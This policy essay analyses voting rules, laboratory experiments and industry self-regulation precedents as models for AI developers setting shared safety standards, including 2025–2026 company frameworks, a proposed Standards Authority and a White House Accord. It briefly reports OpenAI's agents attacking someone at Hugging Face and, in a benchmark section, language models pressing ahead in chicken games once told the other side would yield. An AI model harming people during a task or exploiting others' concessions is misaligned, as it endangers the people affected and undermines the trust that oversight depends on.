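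### Do people vote honestly?

Schmidt and Ockenfels' uniform treatment used the minimum rule, which made an honest proposal a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the others do. Groups in which all four members took part came within 4% of the theoretical result, so few people can have strayed far from that strategy. Experiments on the median rule, where an honest proposal is also dominant, are less reassuring about whether people propose honestly.

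Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*, had groups of five choose a number under three rules. One averaged all five proposals. The Olympic mean, which some sports use for judges' scores, dropped the highest and lowest proposals and averaged the other three. The median rule in effect dropped the two highest and the two lowest. Louis and colleagues prove that, contrary to a common assumption, dropping extreme proposals should not discourage exaggeration unless the rule drops everything except the median. If it drops fewer, every voter except perhaps one should still propose one end of the scale or the other.

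In the earlier example with peaks of 1, 3, 3, 7 and 10, strategic proposals give a level of 4 under averaging, and the median rule gives 3. Under the Olympic mean, three developers still propose 0 and two propose 10, but the rule drops one 0 and one 10 and averages the rest to get 3.3. This moves the result closer to the middle developer's peak, although developers misreport their peaks as much as they do under averaging. The equivalent phantom proposals are 0, 3.3, 6.7 and 10 for the Olympic mean, and 2, 4, 6 and 8 for averaging.

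The laboratory results moved in this direction, with strong differences between each pair of rules. People misreported under every rule, but their proposals came somewhat closer to their true peaks as the rules dropped more proposals, and were most honest under the median rule. The published version, *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (2023), adds that dropping extreme proposals promotes efficiency. Adopting the Olympic mean in an agreement as a compromise between fairness and honesty would therefore make proposals only a little more honest.

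In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, Puppe and Rollmann (2021) studied groups of five dividing a fixed budget among three projects. For AI developers, these might be outside testing, security and the monitoring of released models. The median rule takes the median vote for each project. The three medians may add up to more or less than the budget, so the rule scales them up or down to fit.

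With that adjustment, honest voting is no longer guaranteed to be a voter's best strategy. In an example from the paper, five voters divide 100 units, and their favourite divisions are (20, 20, 60), (10, 65, 25), (10, 8, 82), (70, 10, 20) and (5, 10, 85). If all vote honestly, the medians are 10, 10 and 60, which add up to 80, so the rule scales them up to 12.5, 12.5 and 75. But if the first voter claims to want (35, 35, 30), the medians become 10, 10 and 30, which scale up to 20, 20 and 60, the first voter's true favourite.

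None of Puppe and Rollmann's participants exploited an opportunity of this kind, even though two of their four sets of preferences contained one. In the other two sets, one person was the median voter on all three projects, and everyone voting honestly was the natural equilibrium. The median voter mostly voted honestly. The other four often did not, but many of their proposals were still best replies, because a voter far from the middle can propose many different things without changing the result. Honest voting was rarer than the theory suggests, though still more common than under averaging. Under the averaging rule, participants voted for extremes when they could easily work out that this was their best strategy.

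The median rule nevertheless produced significantly better results for the groups, whether or not people knew one another's preferences. The dishonesty did little harm in this experiment because it came mostly from voters who could not affect the outcome. Developers can't be sure that their own proposals won't affect it. Suppose the developer whose preferred level is 10 expects the outcome to be 4 whatever it does, and carelessly proposes 6. If new evidence has meanwhile led the developer that preferred 4 to propose 8, the five proposals are 1, 3, 6, 7 and 8, and the level is 6. An honest proposal of 10 would have made it 7.

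These mistakes may occur because the median rule's honesty guarantee is hard to see. *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* (2016) applies a stricter test, under which honesty must look best even to someone who can't reason through every combination of the others' proposals. The worst result of honesty must be at least as good as the best result of a lie. With three or more voters, the median rule fails this test. An honest developer with a peak of 7 might get 0, if all its rivals propose 0, while one that lies and proposes 2 might get 7, if all its rivals propose 7. Seeing that honesty is still better requires comparing the two proposals while holding the rivals' proposals fixed.

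The minimum rule passes this test if a chair raises the level step by step until someone objects. If a developer objects below its peak, it gets the current level. If it stays silent, it gets at least that level and can still stop the process at its peak, so it doesn't need to reason about its rivals. The paper shows that, for single-peaked preferences, the only rules that pass the test and respect unanimous wishes are combinations of the minimum rule, the maximum rule and dictatorship. A group that wants a majority to influence the level therefore has to use a rule whose logic needs explaining. This is a smaller obstacle for companies that can hire economists than for students who have a few minutes to understand the rule.

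People also ignored dominant strategies that were easy to see. When Schmidt and Ockenfels had people make individual commitments, the best selfish choice was to commit nothing, but people committed 40% of the level that was best for the group. Many people contribute if they expect others to do so. A company that answers to investors may be less inclined to do this. If so, experiments with students overstate what voluntary pledges can achieve.

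### A race between pairs of strangers

Fernández Domingos and Han studied races with no common standard. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for research volunteers, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each person played a company racing against one other. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. A round paid each player 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

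The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, or each player won 50 if they tied. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would each end up with 59 units. Two who always chose Unsafe could each expect slightly more, about 61 units, if the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 if it was 60% and 7 if it was 90%. Even at 90%, players had a strong incentive to cheat. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice won the whole prize at a 10% risk of a setback, for an expected total of about 99 units.

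After the first round, people chose Unsafe in 64% of decisions when the maximum risk was 10%, and in 56% both when it was 60% and when it was 90%. The planned comparison found no difference because the rates at 60% and 90% were the same. Fernández Domingos and Han had also predicted that people's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, would affect how they acted in the race, but the data did not support this either.

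The difference between 10% and the other two levels is statistically significant, but they added the 10% group later, after seeing the first results. That group also had a different make-up, with about 69% of its members from South Africa compared with 23% in the 60% group. (A caption in the paper gives the direction of this difference the wrong way round, but the averages leave no doubt.)

The findings about opponents, race position and early choices come from an exploratory search for patterns after the data were collected, which makes it easier to mistake chance for a real effect.

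The link with the opponent's conduct is the strongest of the three. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round, equivalent to a rise from a 50% chance to about 70%. But pairs differed in ways that make such a link look stronger. When Fernández Domingos and Han allowed each pair its own general tendency to choose Unsafe, the estimated odds ratio for players who had just chosen Safe fell from about 1.9 to 1.3 and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

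The paper's title attributes unsafe choices to falling behind, but the evidence for this is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, though this effect was statistically significant only in the analysis that also controlled for first-round choices, and then barely. A lead did not have this effect among players who had just chosen Unsafe. In a simpler analysis without these distinctions, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

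People who chose Unsafe in the first round had about a third higher odds of choosing it again later. In the most detailed version of the analysis, their odds were about a quarter higher and the difference was no longer clearly significant. All these factors together explain only a small part of people's choices.

If the response to rivals is real, it matters for how an agreement begins, because one visibly careless release could make other developers careless, and proof that everyone is testing properly could prevent that. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that their estimates don't show that a rival's choice causes the reply. The experiment also contains no negotiation, no standard and no shared disaster, since a setback hurts only the player who took the risk. The prize was worth £2, so losing it mattered little, which makes the 56% at a maximum risk of 90% hard to interpret. It could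 reflect competitive pressure or simply that people enjoy gambling with small sums.

### Mechanisms described to language models

*GT-HarmBench* gave similar dilemmas to AI systems. It used a language model, GPT-5.1, to turn entries in a public catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 short stories with two decision-makers each. In one story, a defence minister decides whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. Each story has the structure of a standard game. The games include 490 prisoner's dilemmas, 317 stag hunts and 379 games of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but the worst outcome follows if neither does.

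The 15 models made the jointly best choice in 61% of cases. In prisoner's dilemmas they averaged 47%, but Claude Opus 4.5 made that choice 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. Because commercial models can differ this much, any result about "AI agents" in general needs to be interpreted carefully.

The test of mechanisms used six models and added a paragraph to each story telling the model that the two sides could exchange messages, sign a contract, face penalties for breaking an agreement, pay each other, or receive private advice from a trusted mediator. The researchers wrote each mechanism in four styles, including a formal and a heavily moral one. All five mechanisms raised the share of jointly best choices, which was 62% without them. The mediator added the most, 31 percentage points, and contracts added the least, 3 points.

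Contracts and messages did harm in games of chicken. Once a contract or message indicated that the other side would give way, a model often pressed ahead, and so did the other side. The share of cases in which neither gave way rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages.

These results show how language models respond to text. In Schmidt and Ockenfels' experiment, the computer stopped members from investing less than they had promised, whereas a model in *GT-HarmBench* only read that an agreement existed. The model had no revenue to lose and no investors or regulators to answer to. The 3 points that contracts added are therefore almost no evidence of what a contract would do among AI developers, whose managers would face real penalties and could take months to decide.

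The findings matter more for software agents that act on a company's behalf, such as those that negotiate shared access to computing power or report to an auditor, because the wording of their instructions could greatly affect their choices. When the researchers added numerical payoffs to the stories, the models made the jointly best choice about 11 percentage points less often in prisoner's dilemmas and games of chicken. When the models were given only the payoffs, they chose the selfish option in about 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. An agent given a spreadsheet of expected profits may therefore cooperate less than one given a description of the danger.

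In the main results, each model played against a copy of itself, which makes coordination easier than between companies that each use their own model. When different models played each other, the share of jointly best choices was 6 percentage points lower on average, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models.

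## What industry standard-setting has achieved in other fields

Competing companies have written rules for themselves for decades, with much more at stake than the small sums in laboratory experiments. The rules differ in who sets them, how much agreement they need and what happens to a company that ignores them.

### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that favourable opinion of the industry in the United States fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and that most people didn't distinguish one company from another. No company could repair the industry's reputation alone, so in October 1989 the members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade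 body, ratified the Responsible Care code (King and Lenox, 2000). According to Nash, trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public distrusts or considers inherently unsafe.

All of the association's roughly 180 members had to adopt the code, which contained more than 100 management practices but set no required levels of performance. Members had to keep reducing waste, for example, but each chose its own target, and a company could have complied by using less office paper. Each year, members assessed their own progress and submitted a report signed by the chief executive, which no outsider had to check. One board member described the approach to enforcement as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the code, but it had never expelled one, and competition law limited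 the other penalties that rivals could impose.

King and Lenox tested the code with data from a federal register in which plants must report their toxic emissions. They covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business. In their sample, 130 companies took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

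Companies were more likely to be members if they were larger, better known, or polluted more than others in the same line of business. The table shows how quickly companies cut their emissions each year compared with non-members in 1987–1989, after allowing for size, initial pollution and other differences.

| | 1987–1989 | 1990–1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-members | baseline | 10.8 percentage points faster |
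| Members | 1.9 points slower (not statistically significant) | 0.2 points slower |

After the code began, non-members cut their emissions much faster than before, while members' cuts hardly sped up. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have helped non-members more, perhaps by drawing the attention of campaigners and regulators to them. Other changes around 1990 could also have contributed.

They attribute the members' record to opportunism, which can take two forms. Under adverse selection, poor performers join to look like everyone else. Membership also works as a kind of insurance, because after an accident a company can argue that it followed accepted practice. Under moral hazard, companies join and then make less effort because nobody checks.

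The evidence for adverse selection is weaker than it first appears. Most of the 1990 members already belonged to a trade association dating back to 1872, so their pollution is poor evidence of which companies the code attracted. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test, and they also polluted more than companies that stayed out, though by a smaller margin. King and Lenox found no sign that clean companies left in protest.

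The finding that members improved more slowly is also uncertain. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the effect was no longer statistically significant, although this method relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately, which would make them look dirtier. The data therefore give good reason to doubt that the code reduced emissions, but are weak evidence that it increased them. They also don't cover accident prevention or the safety of products after sale, where members may have done better.

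An industry representative replied in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the industry had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. Andrew King writes in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited the research with directly helping the programme to improve.

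For AI developers, this record is mainly a reason to be wary of promises to follow a process. A code that required "ongoing" safety testing without specifying how much would let each developer decide for itself, as it does now. Such a code could also make careless developers harder to identify.

### Internet standards: how money slows agreement

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the technical standards that let computers exchange data over the internet. Anyone can submit a proposal to one of its working groups. A proposal needs "rough consensus", usually support from well over 51% of active participants. The group's chair decides whether consensus exists, and a steering group of about twenty experienced members then reviews the proposal and hears appeals. Many American standards bodies follow a similar principle. The American National Standards Institute defines consensus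 as more than a simple majority but not necessarily unanimity, with an effort to resolve every objection.

Requiring more than a majority leaves room for bargaining. Suppose the five developers with peaks of 1, 3, 4, 7 and 10 could change a safety level only if four agreed. Any level from 3 to 7 would then be stable once adopted, because no four developers would want to move it in the same direction. Each developer would have a reason to hold out for a starting point near its own peak, whereas the median rule would give 4 straight away.

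Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, measured how long such bargaining takes. The IETF began as a forum for academic and government researchers, but the share of participants from private companies rose from about 50% in 1993 to over 80% in 2001. Simcoe's model predicts that agreement takes too long when companies profit from the group adopting their own technology and can't easily compensate those who lose. Cash payments would be the simplest compensation, but standards bodies often restrict them, partly for fear of competition law. Payments between companies would help a consensus body reach agreement, but they could corrupt a median vote by letting one developer buy another's proposal.

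Complicated technology also takes longer to standardise, so a correlation between company participation and delay would be weak evidence that commercial conflict causes delay. Simcoe therefore compared IETF standards with a control group of IETF documents that go through the same review but carry no official endorsement, which gives companies little reason to fight over them. If commercial conflict causes delay, a larger share of company participants should slow the standards more than it slows the control group.

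Simcoe found this pattern in proposals submitted between 1993 and 2003. The average standard took 774 days, and each extra percentage point of company participation added 7.8 days, relative to the unendorsed documents. The rise of about 30 points during the 1990s therefore added roughly eight months. The estimate fell to 5.4 days when Simcoe compared only documents from the same working group, and rose to 12.3 days in a version that allowed for authors moving controversial proposals out of the standards process.

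The delays were longest in areas where companies were inventing new products, and small or absent in the older underlying technology. Standards with academic or non-profit authors also took three to six months longer, perhaps because these authors had no patents or products to trade for support. Independent safety researchers could have the same disadvantage in a body where AI developers decide by consensus. Developers would do better to agree on a standard early, before they build products it would affect.

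Delay has some benefits, since the technology can improve while the group argues. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) models consensus as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up. The side with the better technology may hold out longer, so waiting helps to select it. But Farrell and Simcoe find that an immediate random choice can sometimes be better. A median vote is just as fast and takes account of what the parties want, but it requires options that can be ordered on a scale, such as hours of testing. Rival designs for an internet protocol usually can't be ordered this way.

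The IETF cannot punish companies that ignore its standards, and it rarely needs to, because a product that doesn't follow them may not work with other products. Safety standards lack this incentive, since a developer that skips the required tests can still sell a working model, and can sell it sooner.

### Choosing the friendliest body

The IETF has few competitors, and its steering group must approve new working groups so that companies can't look for a more sympathetic group. In other fields, companies can choose among many standard-setting bodies. Lerner and Tirole (2006) model this choice in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*. A tougher body is less likely to approve a proposal, but its approval is more persuasive to users.

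In an invented example, adopting a new product costs a customer 6, and its hidden quality is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10. If a standards body approves every product, customers expect a quality of 5 and don't buy. If it approves only products with a quality of at least 2, the product has an 80% chance of approval, and approved products are worth 6 on average, which is just enough for customers to buy. A body that requires at least 6 would be more convincing, but would approve the product only 40% of the time. The product's owner therefore chooses the most lenient body whose approval will persuade customers to buy.

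If adoption cost 5, the owner could use the body that approves everything. If it cost 7, the owner would need a body that requires at least 4, or could cut its price by 1 and keep the friendlier body. Lerner and Tirole conclude more generally that owners of more attractive standards choose friendlier bodies and make fewer concessions to users.

Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, tested these ideas on nearly 60 bodies. Those friendlier to technology owners demanded fewer concessions, such as free patent licences. Friendlier bodies also tended to handle standards for more mature technology, which users presumably trusted more. The link between friendliness and concessions was stronger in fields with many competing bodies, where owners had more choice. These findings are correlations and concern patents and licences, so they show how companies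 choose between bodies but not how that choice affects safety.

Customers limit companies' shopping for lenient standards bodies only as far as they care about the quality they can't observe. Business customers care much more about an AI model's reliability than about catastrophic risk, so a developer could choose a lenient body for tests of catastrophic risk without losing sales. Lerner and Tirole find that regulation can't improve on companies' private choices for mildly attractive standards, but their model is about persuading users, so the result doesn't settle whether regulation would help when outsiders are harmed.

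A single standards body prevents companies from choosing whichever body suits them best, but it brings all their disputes into one place. Simcoe notes that disputes may be milder when companies with competing technologies join different bodies. For safety, though, separate bodies could lead careless developers to follow a lower standard than careful ones.

### Brokers: FINRA and its supervisor

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that regulates American brokerage firms, and Google and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, have proposed it as a model for frontier AI. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) explains that membership in bodies of this kind is mandatory, so a firm can't choose a more lenient one or do without one, and that the industry pays the costs. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. If every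 governor voted and a simple majority decided, the industry governors would need the votes of at least two public governors to pass anything.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. FINRA's rules need government approval before they take effect, and then bind members with the force of law. The SEC can also add to the rules or delete parts of them. Members can appeal FINRA's penalties to the SEC and then to a federal court. The Cato Institute notes that FINRA can inspect, discipline and even expel firms. Expulsion matters much more here than it did in the chemical industry, because a broker has to belong to FINRA to stay in business, while an expelled chemical company would only have lost its trade association membership.

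Thomas argues that an industry body without pressure from a supervisor would write one set of rules to satisfy the law and then stop. The threat that the supervisor will write the rules itself gives the industry a reason to continue. Members also want inspectors to examine their rivals, and enforcing any given rule will usually benefit some firm because its rivals pay more to comply.

FINRA's critics doubt that these incentives are strong enough. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay millions of dollars occasionally than to comply.

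Kahn also cites a study of a label that FINRA can apply to warn investors about risky firms. In the first year after gaining this power, FINRA labelled no firms. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises lawyers in securities disputes, identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label, based on public records of complaints, regulatory problems and links to expelled firms. SLCG's clients may benefit from such findings, but others can check the records behind the count.

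Other critics think FINRA has too much power. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) refers to an earlier article in the same paper that called for abolishing such bodies because they are opaque and unaccountable and do work that belongs to government.

This evidence doesn't measure how much misconduct FINRA prevents. Every broker has to join, so researchers can't compare members with similar non-members, as King and Lenox did for chemicals. The evidence does show that mandatory membership and a strong supervisor can keep an industry body running and give its rules legal force, but not that the body will penalise its largest members heavily enough to change what they do.

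### Nuclear power: a regulator in the background

The operators of American nuclear power stations also regulate themselves, through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The title of Joseph Rees's book about them, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes their position well, since a serious accident at one station would turn the public against all of them. According to King and Lenox, who contrast INPO with Responsible Care, Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

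The main difference was what could happen to a careless member. The institute assesses stations itself and has twice passed its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, which could then do its own inspection. In one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Rees called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet", a threat that rarely needs to be used.

Two disclosures are too few to show whether the threat made operators behave well or the institute was reluctant to use it. The industry also had fewer companies than the chemical association, so each could more easily watch the others. Government regulation limited competition between them, so an operator that cut corners had less chance of taking a careful rival's customers. In the two-developer table, this would reduce the 4 that a careless developer earns against a careful one. Any of these conditions could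 explain the institute's success, and a single industry can't show which mattered most.

Like nuclear operators, frontier AI developers are few and share a reputation. But they compete much more fiercely, so peer pressure would have to be stronger to work. An AI developer might accept embarrassment in front of its rivals if it could release its model three months earlier.

### Comparing companies that chose to join

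When joining is voluntary, members may differ from non-members before the rules have any effect. In the chemical industry, companies that polluted more were more likely to be members. Among AI developers the opposite could happen, because those that already test thoroughly would lose least by joining. Members would then look safer than outsiders even if the agreement changed nothing.

Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing each company with its own earlier record, or by using a comparison with something similar that the rules don't affect, as Simcoe did with unendorsed documents. For AI, they could check whether developers that joined a standard for catastrophic risks increased their testing for those risks more than their testing of ordinary reliability. But a developer might have joined because it already planned that increase. With only a handful of developers, even a large difference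 could be due to chance.

Rules can also change the behaviour of outsiders. If Responsible Care did push non-members to clean up, comparing them with members understates what it achieved. A similar comparison would overstate the benefits of an AI agreement that slowed its members and encouraged an outside developer to take their customers. The members would look safer than the outsider, but the industry as a whole might not be safer.

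Companies seem most likely to keep to their own rules when someone other than a rival can impose serious consequences for breaking them. Customers do this for internet standards by refusing to buy products that fail to connect. The nuclear regulator could close a station. Responsible Care had nothing comparable in its early years, and FINRA's critics complain that firms can afford its penalties. In the Tuck article, King's list of features of effective programmes includes outside pressure from campaigners or government, impartial checks, and a forum where members can revise the rules.

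King and Lenox also argue that enforcers should be outsiders, since rivals might use penalties to weaken one another, and should know enough to judge each company. The second requirement may be harder to meet. Their own study was possible only because American law required chemical plants to publish their emissions, and they doubt that anyone could repeat it in many other industries. Outsiders would need a similar public record of AI developers' tests to tell whether a standard was working.

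Governments can also make a private standard binding by writing it into law, as lawmakers in the United States often do, according to O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung. They warn that industry employees are heavily represented in the private bodies that develop these standards, which raises the risk that the rules will serve the industry.

A median vote would be hard to fit into this system. According to Thomas, American courts don't let private bodies' rules take effect without government approval, and some have indicated that the government must also be able to edit them. A federal agency would therefore have to approve the level that AI developers chose, and might change it. Developers who expected a change would have a reason to propose levels other than the ones they wanted. A floor fixed in advance would avoid this, but if the agency then accepted any median above the floor, a court might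 question whether it had really supervised the result.

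## How AI developers are setting shared standards in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025 the leading AI developers have published safety frameworks, planned an industry standards body and signed voluntary agreements with governments. None of these sets a common level of strictness, and no published account describes a plan to vote on one. But several include elements that a median rule or another mechanism would need, such as conditional promises, outside auditors and comparable test results.

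### Company frameworks and their rival clauses

In a frontier safety framework, a developer names dangerous capabilities and the safeguards that a model with those capabilities must have. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. All three cover AI that could help with biological weapons and AI that could speed up AI research, and they allow for the possibility that rivals will do less on safety.

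The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework has a looser provision, under which the company's adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

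In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under its new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The policy also separates the measures Anthropic will take whatever others do from a stricter set it recommends for the whole industry. These correspond roughly to two levels in the earlier examples, the one a developer would choose alone and the one it would most like everyone to be held to.

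The rival clauses resemble the offers in a conditional contribution mechanism. "We will do 7 unless a rival does much less" is equivalent to "we will do 7 if our rivals do enough, and less otherwise". But each developer decides for itself whether its condition has been met, and none of the clauses contains a number, so a rival can't work out what it must do to keep everyone else's safeguards in place.

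Suppose five developers have safeguards at levels 1, 3, 4, 7 and 10, and the four stricter ones all have OpenAI's clause. Each of the four may relax to any level above 1, so they could all drop to 2, which would lower the industry average from 5 to 1.8. The clause stops developers from falling below their least careful rival, but otherwise it works much like the minimum rule.

Whether relaxing safeguards is reasonable depends on the danger. If a careless rival has released a model that helps people build biological weapons, attackers will use that model, and OpenAI's safeguards against the same misuse prevent less harm. But losing control of a model is a separate danger at each company. A rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's own agents less likely to attack someone, as they did at Hugging Face in July 2026. A clause that covered only misuse would therefore be easier to defend.

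Anthropic's condition about its lead has a different weakness. If the leader is three months ahead and considers one month significant, it can pause for two months before its promise lapses. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of the race, restraint can last if a leader slows down until its rival draws level and the rival then slows down too. Anthropic's policy covers the leader's part, but once the two are level, neither has a lead, so neither would have to pause. A leader also can't be sure how far ahead it is, because its rivals keep their best models secret.

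### The proposed Standards Authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind and now its chair, proposed an American body, funded mostly by the industry, that would test frontier models before release. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

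The companies had wanted federal oversight. Stan (2026) explains in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The White House told the three companies to reach an industry consensus before the government became involved, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*.

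Requiring consensus favours the company that wants the weakest standard. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had publicly opposed the earlier plan for a public-private regulator, so a consensus that included them might have produced a very lax standard or none. The three companies have instead gone ahead as a small club, much as Schmidt and Ockenfels suggest a few large economies should do for the climate.

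The Authority would support outside organisations that test models before release. It would also write guidelines for reporting safety incidents, set qualifications for independent auditors and define how developers' voluntary commitments should work in practice. The last task may matter most for setting a common level, because developers can't vote on a number until they agree on what it measures. Currently, a model can cross OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks without crossing Google DeepMind's.

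The founders haven't published a voting rule or said what the Authority could do to a member that broke its standards. The membership rules are also undecided, according to 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an account of The Information's report. The first round of evaluations would probably exclude Meta and many developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. The standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

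Membership and voting affect the result as much as the standard's subject does. If the developers with peaks of 4, 7 and 10 founded the Authority and used the median rule, they would choose level 7. If the developers with peaks of 1 and 3 then joined with full votes, the median would fall to 4. The founders with peaks of 7 and 10 therefore have a reason to deny the newcomers a vote, even if they want the standard to bind them.

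This calculation would change if the companies copied the board of FINRA, the brokers' regulator on which they modelled their plan, because its public governors outnumber its industry governors. If such a board took the median of its members' proposals and all the public governors proposed 8, the level would be 8 whatever the industry wanted. With fewer public seats, the industry's proposals would matter more. The working group has considered several outsiders for leading roles, including the former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice as chair, although it hadn't yet approached everyone on its list. An independent chair without a vote would have much less influence over the level than a block of public governors.

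### Which models must undergo tests

The Authority would also choose the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. A median vote may not suit a capability threshold, even though the threshold is a single number, because developers' preferences over it may not be single-peaked.

Suppose three developers have models with capabilities of 5, 6 and 8. Every model at or above a capability threshold must undergo tests that delay its release, and each developer wants its rivals' releases delayed but not its own.

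| Threshold | Models tested | Ranking by developer with 5 | Ranking by developer with 6 | Ranking by developer with 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5, 6 and 8 | worst | middle | best |
| 6 | 6 and 8 | best | worst | middle |
| 7 | 8 only | middle | best | worst |

The middle developer most wants a threshold of 7, which exempts it. If it can't escape testing, it would rather have everyone tested than give its weaker rival an advantage, so it likes 6 least. Honest proposals would be 6, 7 and 5, with a median of 6. By proposing 5 instead of 7, the middle developer can lower the threshold to 5, which it prefers to 6.

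Here the lie leads to more testing, which might please the public, but with other capabilities or rivals it could lead to less. The general problem is that a threshold covers some developers and not others, whereas a common number of testing hours applies to everyone. The Authority could avoid this by testing every new model above a low, fixed threshold and letting members vote only on how thorough the tests should be.

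Members of the working group also disagree about whether the Authority should run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this work, but some members think it has too few resources to test frontier models thoroughly. A body funded by the companies could afford more tests but might hesitate to report bad results. FINRA's critics make this complaint about its treatment of large firms. A government centre is less exposed to that pressure, so the industry could pay for the tests and the centre could choose them.

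### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI signed the non-binding White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force set deadlines for the accord's four central goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The dates below come from the White House's statement, as quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

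| What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a process for internal controls, so that models don't access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways | 31 December 2026 |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

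The Accord is a form of pledge and review. Each company writes its own standards, and a committee of its board checks whether it has followed them. Like the chemical industry's Responsible Care code, the Accord lets members choose their own targets, but it also requires an external auditor. An auditor who checks a company against its own standards can't tell whether those standards are strict enough, and a company can make its audits easier to pass by promising less.

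IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) reports that the controls are supposed to monitor models "around critical areas", which the task force and the companies haven't fully defined. The definition could matter more than the standard. For example, two companies could both truthfully say they monitor 99% of what their AI agents do in critical areas. If one counts a tenth of its agents' work as critical and the other counts half, that 99% covers 9.9% of all the agents' work at the first company and 49.5% at the second.

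The companies must also hire their auditors by the end of December, but the Standards Authority, which would set auditors' qualifications, may not exist until 2027. Each company chooses and presumably pays its own auditor, so a strict auditor risks losing the contract. Bova and colleagues' work on private regulators suggests a partial remedy in which auditors lose their fees if they miss something they should have found, though someone other than the company would have to look for those failures.

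The Accord doesn't weaken the incentive to race in Gan's model, but it may be useful because it brings Meta and Nvidia, which had opposed new regulation, into discussions with the three companies planning the Authority. The task force could ask the six signatories for sealed proposals, for instance on the share of agents' work that each must monitor, and announce only the median. This would need no new organisation, but it would still need a definition of that work and an answer to the antitrust objections below.

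### The Paris call

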